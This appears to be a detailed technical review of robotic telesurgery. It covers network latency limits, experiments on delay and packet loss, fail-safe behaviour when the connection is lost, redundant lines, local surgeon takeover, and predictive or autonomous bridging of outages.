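Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in glass fibre. Every 1,000 kilometres between surgeon and patient therefore adds at least 5 ms to the outward trip and 5 ms to the return:

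minimum round trip in ms = distance in km ÷ 100

Better equipment cannot reduce the delay on a fibre connection below this minimum. The routes surgeons have used take roughly two to four times as long.

| Route | Distance | Minimum | Measured | Measured ÷ minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hirosaki–Mutsu (Morohashi and colleagues) | 150 km | 1.5 ms | 4 ms | 2.7 |
| Hefei–Hangzhou (Tai and colleagues) | 450 km | 4.5 ms | 16.6 ms | 3.7 |
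| Hefei–Beijing (Tai and colleagues) | 1,000 km | 10 ms | 26.4 ms | 2.6 |
| Harbin–Hangzhou (Tai and colleagues) | 2,200 km | 22 ms | 53.3 ms | 2.4 |
| Beijing–Sanya (Wang, Ai and colleagues) | 3,000 km | 30 ms | 49.5 ms | 1.7 |
| Orlando–Shanghai (Patel and colleagues) | 13,000 km | 130 ms | 262 ms | 2.0 |

*Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial, reports delays of 20 to 48 ms over routes of 1,000 to 2,800 kilometres, which fit the same pattern.

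Cables seldom run straight, and each router adds a little delay. The connection from Beijing to Sanya was faster than the one from Harbin to Hangzhou although it was 800 kilometres longer, so the choice of route matters as much as the distance. Patel and colleagues put a relay server in San Francisco to force their data onto the best cable across the Pacific. They cut the delay from 480 to 250 ms by changing the routing and equipment. A public 5G connection had a delay of 375 ms, partly because poor reception in the operating theatre meant that packets had to be resent.

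The minimum delay set by the speed of light in fibre can also be used to check published figures. *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* reports a delay of 164 ms between Asia and the Middle East. Light in fibre needs 140 ms for the 28,000-kilometre round trip, which leaves only 24 ms for everything else. Either the robot was several times faster than the others described here or, more probably, the reported figure leaves out most of the delay added by the equipment.

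Satellite links can be much slower than wired ones. *Communication Requirements in 5G-Enabled Healthcare Applications* describes an experiment between London, Ontario, and Halifax, Nova Scotia, in which the round trip took 64 ms by wire and 580 ms by satellite. A geostationary satellite orbits about 36,000 kilometres up. The command has to travel up to the satellite and back down, and so does the returning picture. Those four trips take about 480 ms even at the speed of light.

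### How far the instrument moves unseen

Latency matters because the instrument keeps moving while the picture is on its way:

unseen distance = tool speed × latency

Yuan and colleagues measured instrument speeds while operators sewed pig kidneys outside the body. With a network delay of 5 ms, the instruments averaged 22 millimetres a second. The robot itself added 150 ms, for a total delay of 155 ms, so an instrument at that speed moved about 3.5 millimetres before the operator saw it move. With a network delay of 900 ms, the operators slowed to 15 millimetres a second, but the total delay was now more than a second, so the instrument moved 16 millimetres before they saw it move. To keep that distance at 3.5 millimetres, they would have had to slow to about 3 millimetres a second.

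Stopping takes longer still, because the surgeon also needs time to react. If an instrument touches something it should not, the picture has to travel to the surgeon, the surgeon has to respond, and the command has to travel back:

stopping distance = tool speed × (latency + reaction time)

If the surgeon takes a quarter of a second to react and the latency is 170 ms, an instrument moving at 22 millimetres a second travels 9 millimetres after contact. Without latency, it would travel 5.5 millimetres. The speed used here is an average, and a fast sweep would carry the instrument further. Stronger motion scaling reduces the distance because the same hand movement moves the tip more slowly.

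### Why surgeons slow down, overshoot or wait

People reaching for something make a large movement towards it and then correct by eye. If the video is delayed, the corrections come late. The surgeon sees the instrument short of the needle and keeps moving it, although it has already arrived. When the overshoot appears on the screen, the surgeon pulls back, again for too long. *Feasibility of long-range telesurgical robotic radical gastrectomy in a live porcine model* cites a review that found this pattern, in which small delays did not slow the approach but larger ones made the instrument swing back and forth around the target.

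Operators naturally slow down when the picture is delayed, because the instrument then travels less distance before they see it move. With longer delays, they make a short movement, stop, wait for the picture to catch up and then move again. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, people following a path switched to this method at delays beyond about 1.5 seconds. They stayed accurate but took longer. When the experimenters set the pace, participants could not stop and wait, and their accuracy fell sharply. A surgeon can usually wait for the picture, but not when a vessel is bleeding.

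### When the hand control pushes back

Some robots send the force at the instrument tip back to motors in the hand control, so the surgeon feels resistance. According to *A Review of Robotic Surgery*, such a system should feel realistic, which engineers call transparency, and remain stable whatever the surgeon and the tissue do. Delay makes it hard to achieve both.

Delayed force feedback can move the surgeon's hand, while a delayed picture can only mislead the surgeon. Suppose the tissue behaves like a spring that resists with one newton for every millimetre it is pressed. The surgeon pushes in five millimetres at ten millimetres a second, then immediately pulls back at the same speed. Without delay, the surgeon puts in 12.5 millijoules of energy on the way in, and the spring returns all of it on the way out.

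With a round-trip delay of 200 ms, the hand control presents the force from two millimetres earlier in the movement. On the way in, it resists too weakly, and the surgeon puts in only 4.5 millijoules. On the way out, it pushes too hard and returns 18.5 millijoules. The motors supply the extra 14 millijoules.

That surplus throws the hand back further than real tissue would. The robot follows late and loses contact, the force disappears late, and the hand, still braced against it, drives forward and hits the tissue harder. Unless friction and the surgeon's grip absorb the surplus, each swing is bigger than the last. For a steady back-and-forth movement, the surplus per cycle is

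E = π k A² sin(2π f T)

where k is the stiffness of the tissue, A is how far the hand moves to either side of the middle, f is the number of cycles per second and T is the round-trip delay. When T is short compared with a cycle, the surplus grows with both delay and stiffness. A system that is calm against fat may therefore shake against bone.

Engineers call a device passive if it never gives out more energy than it has stored or taken in. A spring is passive, and so is any combination of springs, weights and brakes, which is why none of them can start to shake by itself. The delayed connection is not passive. One remedy is to track the energy at the hand control and apply braking when more has come out than gone in. Another is to transmit a particular mixture of force and speed, known as wave variables, which makes a connection with a constant delay behave like a long elastic rod that can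 store energy but not create it. Both methods restore stability but make hard contact feel softer or more sluggish than it should.

*Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* reports that the IEEE 1918.1 standard specifies a latency of 10 to 100 ms for touch data in telesurgery. Signals between Orlando and Shanghai took about 131 ms in each direction, which is above that range.

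### Testing three kinds of bad connection

Real networks also lose data. To compare the effects of loss and delay, Zhang and colleagues built NetFI, a program that intercepts the commands between a console and a simulated robot and delays or discards some of them. Fifteen engineering graduate students used the simulated robot to move six virtual pegs from one set of posts to another, passing each peg between two grippers in mid-air. Each student did three runs on a good connection and one on each of nine bad connections, in random order, for a total of 180 runs and 1,080 peg transfers.

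The delays varied around averages of 100, 300 and 500 ms. The packet loss came in bursts, as it does on wireless networks, and removed 10, 30 or 50% of the commands. Communication loss stopped all commands for random periods of up to three seconds in the mild setting, one second in the medium setting and two seconds in the severe setting. The gaps between these periods were at least 8.5 seconds in the mild setting and at least one second in the other two.

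| Connection | Mean time per transfer | Successful transfers | Recoverable errors in about 90 transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 22.1 s | 99.6% | 14 |
| Delay, 100 ms | 27.1 s | 95.6% | 20 |
| Delay, 300 ms | 34.1 s | 92.2% | 47 |
| Delay, 500 ms | 47.9 s | 92.2% | 75 |
| Packet loss, 10% | 24.4 s | 93.2% | 28 |
| Packet loss, 30% | 26.6 s | 97.8% | 27 |
| Packet loss, 50% | 36.2 s | 95.5% | 34 |
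| Communication loss, mild | 28.9 s | 100% | 17 |
| Communication loss, medium | 47.4 s | 95.5% | 67 |
| Communication loss, severe | 64.3 s | 97.7% | 37 |

The errors were collisions, dropped pegs that the student could pick up again, repeated attempts at the same movement, and instruments moving out of view. A transfer failed if the peg landed where the student could not retrieve it or ended up on the wrong post.

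Transfers were slowest under severe communication loss, taking almost three times as long as normal, but the students made half as many errors as they did with a 500 ms delay. Medium loss, with shorter and less predictable interruptions, caused nearly twice as many errors as severe loss. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people move more cautiously when conditions are obviously bad. A delay is less obvious, since the robot still follows commands and the picture keeps moving.

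The success rates are too close together to rank the conditions. The difference between 92.2% and 97.7% is five failed transfers, and one student caused three of the six failures at 10% packet loss. The times and error counts are more informative. At all three delay levels, the extra time per transfer was 40 to 50 times the delay, as expected if a transfer consists of a few dozen small movements and the operator checks each by eye before making the next.

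Delay and packet loss also affected the students' hand movements differently. When this system loses a packet, the instrument never makes that part of the movement, so the hand travels further than the instrument and eventually runs out of room. The students pressed the clutch to reposition their hands 9 times per run on a good connection, 23 times at 50% packet loss and 25 times under severe communication loss. With a 500 ms delay, they pressed it only 11 times because every command still arrived. During interruptions, they also made small test movements to check whether the connection was back.

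Poor connections affected movements towards a target most. Bringing the second gripper to a peg held in the air took 5.6 seconds on a good connection, 12.9 seconds with a 500 ms delay and 20.2 seconds under severe communication loss. About 70% of the collisions happened during this movement. Closing the gripper took only a second or two in most conditions. Surgeons might therefore want the most help from software when bringing two instruments together, for example to pass a needle between them.

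The participants were students, not surgeons, and the paper's "experts" are the top third by performance on a good connection. The pegs were rigid, so the experiment cannot show how often delay leads to torn tissue. Yuan and colleagues' pig kidney experiment provides a little evidence on that. With ordinary telesurgery, tissue tore in none of 15 stitches at 300 ms of network delay, two at 600 ms and seven at 900 ms.

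NetFI disturbed only the commands, not the video. This hardly matters for delay, because the operator experiences only the sum of the delays in both directions. But the packet-loss results are probably far too favourable, because Zhang and colleagues' students still saw a perfect picture while losing up to half their commands. In an experiment over 2,000 kilometres that Zhang and colleagues cite, losing 3 to 7% of packets was enough to corrupt the picture. A clinical robot would also enter a fail-safe state during a long interruption instead of resuming as soon as commands returned.

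### How much latency is too much

Proposed limits on delay range from 100 ms to 500 ms or more. In 2005, Mehran Anvari, whose team ran the Canadian telesurgery service, had five surgeons thread, stitch and cut on a test bench with delays of up to 500 ms. They finished every task, but took longer and made more errors as the delay grew. *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery* cites the experiment to support accepting 500 ms, while Zhang and colleagues cite it as evidence that performance worsens significantly above 300 ms. Both readings are fair, because the surgeons could still finish the tasks at 500 ms, but did them less well.

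Xu, Perez and colleagues (2014), in *Determination of the latency effects on surgical performance*, gave 16 medical students a dissection and a needle-driving exercise on a simulator. The students faced delays of up to one second in random order, without knowing the length of each. Their performance worsened gradually as the delay grew. Xu and colleagues called delays up to 200 ms ideal and 300 ms suitable. They thought 400 to 500 ms might be acceptable but tiring, and 600 to 700 ms acceptable only for simple, low-risk procedures. These ratings are based partly on what the students felt was safe, and medical students have little experience in judging that.

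The strictest limit, 100 ms, comes from *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery*. Its 34 participants, from medical students to senior robotic surgeons, worked on targets moving side to side 12 times a minute, roughly the rate of breathing. Moving six rings from one hand to the other and onto new rods took 40.7 seconds with no delay, 47.0 at 70 ms, 51.2 at 100 ms and 58.7 at 150 ms. The argument for 100 ms is that times rose significantly between 100 and 150 ms but not between 70 and 100 ms, and that senior surgeons with a 100 ms delay did about as well as novices with none.

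That argument is weaker than it looks, because times also rose significantly between 0 and 70 ms, so the same test could have put the limit at zero. Matching a novice is also an odd standard for a surgeon brought in for superior skill. Participants always faced the delays in increasing order, so practice and tiredness may have distorted the results. The moving target is still an improvement on earlier experiments, because organs move.

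Wang, Ai and colleagues had six experienced surgeons perform tasks on pigs, including removing part of a kidney, with delays of 170, 270 and 320 ms. The surgeons completed every task but reported significantly more effort and time pressure at 320 ms. The team made this the upper limit but tested no longer delays, so they did not find the point at which surgery fails.

| | Participants and task | What the latency covers | Range tested | Proposed limit |
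|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anvari's team (2005) | 5 surgeons, test bench | Delay added to the connection | 0–500 ms | Possible at 500 ms |
| Xu and colleagues | 16 medical students, simulator | Nearly the whole loop | 0–1,000 ms | 200 ms ideal, 300 ms suitable |
| *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery* | 34 people, moving targets | Network and video coding | 0–300 ms | 100 ms |
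| Wang, Ai and colleagues | 6 surgeons, pigs | Whole loop | 170–320 ms | 320 ms |

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies included different parts of the delay in their latency figures. The 100 ms limit excludes a mechanical delay of up to 100 ms, so the total delay from hand to screen could be as much as 200 ms, the top of the range that Xu and colleagues called ideal. The limit from the pig operations is close to their 300 ms. The remaining differences come mostly from what each team counted as acceptable: finishing the task, feeling safe, or working without measurable loss of speed. None of the experiments measured harm to patients.

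*Latency thresholds in telesurgery* (Asif, Javaid and colleagues, 2026) asks whether current clinical claims are over-optimistic. One reason to think so is that researchers compare network delays with limits meant for the whole loop. Tai and colleagues describe their total latency as well below 200 ms but do not report measuring it. If their robot had the same 120 ms equipment delay as in the pig operations, the total on their longest route was about 174 ms, only about 26 ms under the limit.

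A single limit on delay may not suit both surgeons when two share control of a robot. In *Effects of communication delay in the dual cockpit remote robotic surgery system*, the surgeon giving instruction needed a delay below 150 ms, while the surgeon being instructed could follow at 150 ms or more. The industry guidelines from Wang, Buehler and colleagues set no number, on the grounds that the acceptable delay depends on the procedure.

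### From Orlando to Shanghai

The pig operations by Patel and colleagues went beyond most of these limits. On 29 February and 1 March 2024, two surgeons in Florida removed ten kidneys from five pigs in Shanghai, using a Toumai robot made by MicroPort. An assistant beside the animals placed clips and changed instruments. On the last pig, the surgeons first cut a piece three centimetres across from each kidney and sewed up the gap, as they would when removing a small tumour. To do this, they clamped the artery for 18 minutes on one kidney and 21 minutes on the other. The operations took 33 minutes on average, with no complications, and the surgeons never had to switch to another method.

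The reported 296 ms excludes the time the robot took to move. If the Toumai's equipment delay was similar to the 120 ms in the Beijing–Sanya operations, the surgeons waited about 380 ms to see their movements. At first they found it difficult to coordinate with the delayed picture, but they learned to adjust their speed. They had trained for two days in Shanghai and left the harder operation until last.

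These results show that two very experienced surgeons can remove a healthy pig's kidney at this latency. Patel and colleagues counted a delay as acceptable if it did not prevent them from completing the steps, which is the most lenient of the standards above. The team killed the pigs afterwards, so any later complications are unknown. MicroPort paid for the trial. Patel and colleagues would prefer a latency below 150 ms and want further improvement before anyone tries this route on patients. Even a direct cable would need 130 ms for the round trip. The equipment adds 120 ms, making the total delay from hand to screen 250 ms, so this route can reach 150 ms only if the equipment delay becomes much shorter.

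### Showing the instrument early

Because distance sets a minimum delay, some engineers try to make long delays easier to work with. The console receives the surgeon's hand movements before the robot does, so it can draw a virtual instrument where the real one is about to be. Yuan and colleagues overlaid a virtual instrument on the endoscope picture. It appeared about 21 ms after the computer received the movement data, and the real instrument caught up later.

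At 300 ms of network delay, the drawing shortened a peg-transfer task by only 4%. At 900 ms it cut the time from 280 to 242 seconds, recovering only a quarter of the 152 seconds the delay had added. It also raised the completion rate from 36 to 50% and reduced the number of torn stitches from seven in 15 to three. Yuan and colleagues have since used the drawing in three operations on patients, with a total latency of 450 ms.

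The drawing matched the real instrument to within two millimetres in the area within four centimetres of the point where the team had aligned them. Further away, the error reached almost eight millimetres. The system predicts only the instruments' movement and does not model how tissue stretches, slips and bleeds, so the surgeon can see early where the needle will go but still has to wait to see its effect on the tissue.

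## What happens when the connection is lost

Communication loss is a period in which no data arrive. A surgeon can cope with latency by slowing down, but during communication loss can neither see the patient nor move the instruments. Until the connection returns or someone beside the patient takes over, the robot can only follow rules its engineers wrote in advance.

### From the first missing packet to the local surgeon

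Suppose a digger cuts the network cable while a surgeon is sewing up a kidney 1,000 kilometres away. The console sends packets even when the surgeon's hands are still, so a gap in the packets indicates a network problem rather than a pause in the surgeon's work.

For the first few hundredths of a second, a lost connection looks the same as jitter, the ordinary variation in packet delay. Software on the patient's side restarts a timer whenever a packet arrives and treats missing packets as late until the timer runs out. The surgeon notices nothing yet because the screen is still showing video that arrived before the break.

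After perhaps a tenth of a second, the timer runs out and the robot enters its fail-safe state. Zhang and colleagues describe this as the typical response to a total loss of communication. The arms hold still, cutting and heating stop, and an alarm sounds for the local team. The console needs its own timer to warn the surgeon, because the robot can no longer send it a message.

The system then tries a second network. If that works, the remote surgeon checks the new picture, lines up the hand controls with the instruments and carries on. If it fails, the local surgeon takes over at a console beside the patient, or the local team removes the instruments and continues with conventional keyhole or open surgery.

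A connection that fails in only one direction is harder to detect than a complete loss. If the video stops but commands still reach the robot, the robot's timer never runs out. The surgeon may mistake the frozen picture for a still scene and keep moving the instruments without seeing where they are going. To prevent this, the console has to check how old the picture is and stop sending commands when it is out of date.

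A connection can also become too poor to use without failing completely. *Robotic telesurgery* (Sun, Cai and Ji, 2026) recommends a graded response: pause, lock the arms, change the route or start a local takeover, according to thresholds that the teams set before the operation. *"5G wireless + wired network"-based multi-console robotic telesurgery* (Ye, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes an operation in which surgeons in Beijing removed a kidney from a patient in Liaoyang, 700 kilometres away. The surgeon in Liaoyang would have taken over if latency had risen above 350 ms, but it averaged 220 ms and never reached the limit. Sun and colleagues warn against relying on such averages, because the danger often comes from a brief peak in latency at a critical step.

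### How long the robot should wait

The robot stops if the gap between packets exceeds a set limit. This limit must be long enough to allow for late packets but short enough to detect a lost connection quickly. A console that sends 1,000 packets a second sends 10.8 million in a three-hour operation. If the limit is so short that one gap in a million exceeds it, the robot stops unnecessarily about 11 times.

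If the timer is too long, the robot may act on outdated commands. Some control software fills gaps in the commands by continuing the last movement. Yuan and colleagues measured an average instrument speed of 22 millimetres a second. At that speed, the tip travels 2.2 millimetres in 100 milliseconds and 11 millimetres in 500 milliseconds.

A robot that waits for the next command can instead make a sudden large movement when a stalled connection clears, because the delayed packets can arrive together and some control software adds their movements into a single command. After a 300 ms stall at the same speed, that command would move the tip 6.6 millimetres at once. If the surgeon's foot was on the pedal when the connection failed, the cutting current may also stay on until the timer runs out.

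In *Activity-Aware Recovery from Network Communication Loss in Teleoperated Robotic Surgery*, Roodabeh and Alemzadeh (2026) compared four ways of setting the timer. They replayed recordings of people moving pegs with a surgical robot, discarded a quarter of the packets and delayed the rest by an average of 50 ms. When a timer ran out, their software filled the gap with predicted commands.

| Timer setting | False alarms | Missed losses | Time to detect a loss | Deviation from the intended path |
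|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between packets | 0% | 33% | 131 ms | 12.3 mm |
| Median gap | 27% | 2% | 85 ms | 8.1 mm |
| Median gap plus one standard deviation | 0.2% | 26% | 115 ms | 9.2 mm |
| Adaptive | 0.8% | 19% | 94 ms | 3.6 mm |

A few very late packets raise the average gap between packets, so a timer set to the average waits too long and misses a third of the losses. A timer set to the median gap detects nearly all of them but often reacts to packets that are only slightly late. An adaptive timer waits for the median gap plus a margin, which shrinks when the last command was a large movement. It reacted 9 ms later than the median timer on average, but the instrument strayed less than half as far because the adaptive timer reacted fastest after large movements, when a missing command matters most.

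A false-alarm rate of 0.8% is tolerable if each false alarm only inserts a few predicted movements, but it would be far too high if each one stopped the operation. A robot that halts therefore needs a longer timer than one that predicts, especially on mobile networks, where Zhang and colleagues report that bursts of lost packets can last hundreds of milliseconds. One option is to set two time limits: a short one after which the instruments pause but can resume by themselves, and a longer one after which a surgeon has to restart them.

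### Why holding still can harm the patient

A robot can hold its instruments still, but the patient's lungs and heart keep moving and an open blood vessel keeps bleeding. The danger depends on what the instruments were doing when the connection failed.

An instrument in free space is the easiest case. If it is well clear of any organ, it can stay there for minutes, and the assistant can pull it out if the local surgeon needs the space.

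A locked arm holds its instrument still while the tissue it grips moves with the patient's breathing. If breathing shifts the organ by five millimetres and the tissue resists with one newton per millimetre, each breath adds five newtons to the pull. A surgeon at the controls would let the instrument move slightly to reduce this force. Opening the jaws would relieve the pull but might drop bowel that the surgeon was holding clear of a cutting instrument. The anaesthetist can reduce the movement by briefly pausing the ventilator.

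Losing the connection partway through a stitch is worse, because the curved needle passes through both edges of the wound. If the arm holds the needle still while the tissue moves, the needle can cut sideways through it. The assistant cannot pull the instrument straight out, because the curved needle would tear the hole it made. Someone has to either finish the stitch or back the needle out along its curve.

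If the connection drops while an instrument is clamping a bleeding vessel, the robot should hold still, because letting go could be fatal. Its fail-safe state therefore has to maintain the grip force as well as the arm's position. But the clamp cannot stay on indefinitely. In Wang, Xia and colleagues' randomised trial of telesurgery, surgeons removing part of a kidney cut off its blood supply for a median of 16 minutes. A five-minute outage during that step would lengthen the time without blood by almost a third.

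If the robot stops while a vessel is bleeding and unclamped, the patient keeps losing blood. In *Construction of redundant communications to enhance safety against communication interruptions*, Morohashi, Hakamada and colleagues (2023) had four surgeons control bleeding from a needle hole in a pig's kidney vein from 100 kilometres away. The team cut one of the two communication lines as the bleeding began, but the other kept working. The surgeons took 8.9 seconds on average to press on the hole. A complete outage of ten seconds at that moment would have roughly doubled the delay. Sewing the hole shut took another five minutes on average, so an outage is much more likely to happen during the repair than at the moment of injury.

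These cases need different responses, but a simple fail-safe state is the same for all of them. The local team has to know what each instrument is holding before moving any of them.

### Using a second line

Hospitals can avoid many outages by connecting the two sites with more than one line. A second line can take over if the main one fails, or both can carry the same data all the time.

Morohashi and colleagues used the second method between Hirosaki and Towada in northern Japan. Their equipment sent a complete copy of the video and commands over each line, and the receiver used whichever copy of a packet arrived first. When the faster line failed, the copies on the slower line arrived a few milliseconds later, and a buffer between the console and the robot covered the gap. The drawback is that each line needs enough bandwidth to carry all the video and commands.

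The team tested the system in 16 operations on pigs, including removals of the stomach, gallbladder and kidney. They cut a line 92 times and restored one 83 times, without telling the surgeons when. The surgeons pressed a pedal whenever they noticed something wrong. They pressed it 15 times, but never when a line was cut or restored. The team attributed these presses to slight shaking of the arm and mist on the camera.

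This is strong evidence that a surgeon can keep working when one line fails. It doesn't show what happens in a complete outage, because one line was always working. Both lines came from the same company, so a fault at that company could have disabled them together.

If two lines are each down 0.1% of the time and fail independently, both are down together 0.0001% of the time. But if one failure in a hundred affects both, perhaps because the cables run through the same duct, these shared failures add 0.001%, ten times as much. Past a certain point, keeping the lines separate matters more than making each one more reliable.

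In *Ensuring communication redundancy and establishing a telementoring system for robotic telesurgery*, Wakasa, Hakamada and colleagues (2024) paired lines from three different companies. Eighteen surgeons operated on artificial gallbladders and stomachs over 150 kilometres while the team cut and restored one line at a time. None of the disturbances the surgeons reported coincided with a line being cut or restored. The Japan Surgical Society's *Clinical practice guidelines for telesurgery 2022* recommend using lines of different types and from different companies. Under the guidelines, hospitals should also check beforehand that the operation is not disturbed by losing a line, switching to another or switching back.

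### Lining up the hands and instruments again

By the time the connection returns, the surgeon's hands will probably have moved while the instruments stayed still. If the robot copies the position of the hands directly, it will immediately start moving the instruments to match. At 3:1 scaling, a hand that drifted three centimetres during the outage would make the instrument tip jump one centimetre.

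When the connection returns, many systems keep the instrument from jumping to the hand's new position by sending only changes in position, as they do after the surgeon uses the clutch in an ordinary operation. The instrument's angle and grip may still not match the surgeon's hand. If the surgeon's wrist has turned, the instrument no longer points the way the hand does, and the next movement may go in an unexpected direction. If the surgeon has relaxed a finger and thumb while the jaws are still closed on a vessel, a robot that copies the new grip will open the jaws.

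The system has to keep the instruments still until the hand controls match them in angle and grip. The direction check on *ARTS* already does part of this. Another solution is to lock the hand controls as soon as the connection fails, so they cannot drift.

Locking does not help when the local surgeon takes over at a different console, whose hand controls were never aligned with the instruments. The system must also ensure that only one console is in control. If the network recovers a minute after the handover, the system must ignore commands from the remote surgeon until the local surgeon gives control back. It must also discard any old packets still waiting in a queue.

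### The safeguards on the Edge MP1000

Surgeons in two of the Chinese trials used the Edge MP1000, a robot made by a company in Shenzhen. In Wang, Xia and colleagues' trial, data travelled between Beijing and four other cities over dedicated lines, which do not share their capacity with ordinary internet traffic. Two telecommunications companies supplied the lines, which each carried 60 megabits a second, and there was also a back-up connection.

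Tai and colleagues used three networks for their 18 operations: a dedicated line, commercial broadband and 5G. The spare networks were on "hot standby", meaning they were already running and could take over without first setting up a connection. The video needed only about 13 megabits a second, less than a quarter of the dedicated line's capacity. The system also sent extra data so that the receiver could rebuild scattered lost packets, though this doesn't help when no data arrives at all.

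During the randomised trial, software measured the network delay, the display delay and the number of lost video frames to give early warning of a failing connection. A separate team monitored the system, and engineers inspected the lines before each operation. The surgeon and the local team spoke over a separate 5G link, so they could still talk if the surgical data stopped. They would need to talk in an outage because the remote surgeon knows best what each instrument was doing.

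The last safeguard was a back-up console in the patient's operating theatre, from which the local surgeon could control the same arms and instruments. Switching to this console is much quicker than removing the robot, and it leaves any clamp in place. But it protects only against failures of the network or the remote console, because neither console can move the patient-side robot if that breaks down.

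### No measured handover times

Neither MP1000 trial reports how long a handover or a switch between networks takes. Wang, Xia and colleagues write that switching to local control "can be rapid", and Tai and colleagues write that the local surgeon can take over "immediately and seamlessly".

The trials offered little opportunity to measure a real handover. None of the 32 patients who had telesurgery in the randomised trial needed one, but with so few operations the true rate could still be as high as about 9%. The connections in that trial lost an average of at most 1.5 video frames per operation. Tai and colleagues completed all 18 of their operations remotely and lost no frames.

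Ye and colleagues did transfer control during surgery. Two surgeons in Beijing and one in Liaoyang passed it between their three consoles as the operation required. They report no transfer times either, and they planned the transfers and made them over a working connection, so no alarm sounded and nobody had to work out what had failed. The interruptions in the two Japanese experiments were deliberate and never cut both lines. Accidental losses also happen, such as the loss of video in the 2008 da Vinci tests on pigs.

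The time that a patient spends without a surgeon in control is a sum:

time without control = detecting the loss + deciding to take over + reaching the console + aligning the controls + understanding the scene

Detection takes about a tenth of a second in Roodabeh and Alemzadeh's simulation. The other parts of the delay depend on people and are probably much longer. A local surgeon who is already sitting at the back-up console and watching the same picture avoids most of the delay. A surgeon who is assisting at the table has to leave it, sit down at the console and work out what the remote surgeon was doing, and would have to scrub again before returning to the table.

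A team could easily measure this by cutting every line without warning during an operation on a pig and timing how long the local surgeon took to press on a bleeding vessel. Until someone publishes such figures, "immediately" describes how the system is supposed to work, and a hospital cannot use it to estimate how much blood a patient might lose.

### Robots that bridge the gap themselves

Some researchers want the robot to do more than hold still when the connection fails. Ishida and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-autonomous assistance for telesurgery under communication loss*, studied people operating a virtual robot while the connection failed at random for up to three seconds. They proposed a Kalman filter, a standard method for predicting an object's movement from its recent position and speed. Roodabeh and Alemzadeh extended the filter to predict rotation and tested it on their recordings.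 It reduced deviations from lost packets by only 25 to 35% on average, because it could not predict when a person would change direction.

*A Digital Twin for Telesurgery under Intermittent Communication* (Wang, Barragan and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lets the surgeon keep working during an outage. It uses a digital twin, a simulation that copies the robot and its surroundings. When the connection fails, the real robot holds still and the camera picture freezes. The surgeon continues with a virtual instrument drawn over the frozen picture, and the computer stores the movements. When the connection returns, the real robot replays them at double speed.

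The surgeon keeps moving during the replay, so the robot has to work through the stored movements while new ones arrive:

catch-up time = length of outage ÷ (replay speed − 1)

At double speed, a one-second outage takes one second to make up. At one and a half times normal speed, it would take two.

Eight engineering students used the system to move three pegs across a board and back, with outages averaging 0.8 seconds after every 3.2 seconds of normal connection. They also did the task with the hand controls locked during outages. The average time fell from 179 seconds with locked controls to 137 seconds with the digital twin, a reduction of 23%. The connection was down for only 20% of the time, so the outages alone don't explain the whole reduction. Wang, Barragan and colleagues suggest that locking the controls also slows people down afterwards, as they pick up the interrupted movement.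 Two of the eight students were almost no faster with the digital twin.

In this design, the robot only carries out the surgeon's own movements late, so its level of autonomy hardly changes. The danger is that the surgeon made those movements without seeing the patient. The pegboard stayed still while the picture was frozen, but bowel might slide under the instrument or a vessel might start to bleed. The robot would then replay movements that no longer fitted, at twice the speed, which would halve the time anyone had to stop it. Wang, Barragan and colleagues designed the method for short outages in fairly static scenes and accept that moving tissue may need a different method.

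For the first two seconds that Roodabeh and Alemzadeh's robot receives no commands, an AI model predicts what the surgeon would have done. The model uses the previous second of video and instrument movement, and an estimate of the current step, such as "grasp the peg". If the connection is still down after two seconds, the robot finishes moving the current peg by itself, combining movements learned from human demonstrations. It then stops and waits for the surgeon to restart it.

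The researchers tested the method on recordings of eight people using a da Vinci and two using Raven, a research robot. When half the packets were missing and nothing filled the gaps, the instrument strayed up to 26 millimetres from the intended path. With the AI model's predictions, it strayed less than 4.5 millimetres. In simulations of a complete outage, the deviation averaged 3.9 millimetres if the connection failed as the gripper approached the peg, and about one millimetre if it failed near the end of the transfer. When only the two-second prediction method was used for the whole outage, the deviation for a failure during the approach was 9.7 millimetres.

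The figures are promising for a pegboard task, but in surgery a tumour could be four millimetres from an artery. The calculation also matched the two paths by shape and ignored differences in timing, so a robot that made the right movement too early could still score well. No surgeon was operating live, and the experiment involved no tissue.

This response to a lost signal gives the robot more autonomy while nobody is directing it. During a long outage, a robot normally at Level 0 on Yang and colleagues' scale would carry out a task by itself, as at Level 2, but without the surgeon's supervision that Level 2 assumes. The average durations of the steps in a peg transfer add up to 22 seconds. If the connection failed at the start, the robot could work for most of that time while the remote surgeon could neither see nor stop it.

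Sun and colleagues see limited autonomy as a useful buffer against short interruptions, provided that the surgeon keeps final control. The remote surgeon loses that control in a complete outage, so a local surgeon would have to watch the robot and be ready to stop it. But a local surgeon watching that closely could often take over the operation instead.

Bridging is therefore easiest to justify for gaps of a fraction of a second, which are too short for a person to respond to. In two seconds, an instrument moving at average speed can travel more than four centimetres. To finish a surgical task after that, the robot would have to recognise when the tissue no longer matches its plan, and none of these experiments tested that ability.

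### What the local surgeon must be able to do

All these safeguards ultimately rely on the local surgeon, who must first make the patient safe by identifying what each instrument is holding, keeping any clamp closed, stopping bleeding and finishing or removing a half-placed stitch. Someone must then complete the operation, with the robot or by another method. Sun and colleagues say that the local team must be able to perform the critical steps alone or convert to another kind of surgery. They recommend rehearsing the takeover and choosing operations with clear anatomy and manageable bleeding. In a serious emergency, the local team should take over at once while the remote surgeon, if still connected, gives advice.

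Patients gain most from a remote specialist when no local surgeon can do the operation as well, but the handover after a lost connection is also most dangerous in those hospitals. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that needing a skilled team beside the patient limits how widely hospitals can use telesurgery. Wakasa and colleagues warn that an interruption could be fatal while a remote expert is supporting an inexperienced surgeon.

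The Chinese trials probably had better back-up than a small hospital would. Both required operating surgeons to have done at least 500 robotic procedures. In the randomised trial, surgeons in Beijing operated on patients in the other four cities and vice versa, so every hospital had its own expert robotic surgeons. The trials show that telesurgery can work between such hospitals, but not that an outage would be safe where the local surgeon has done only a few robotic operations.

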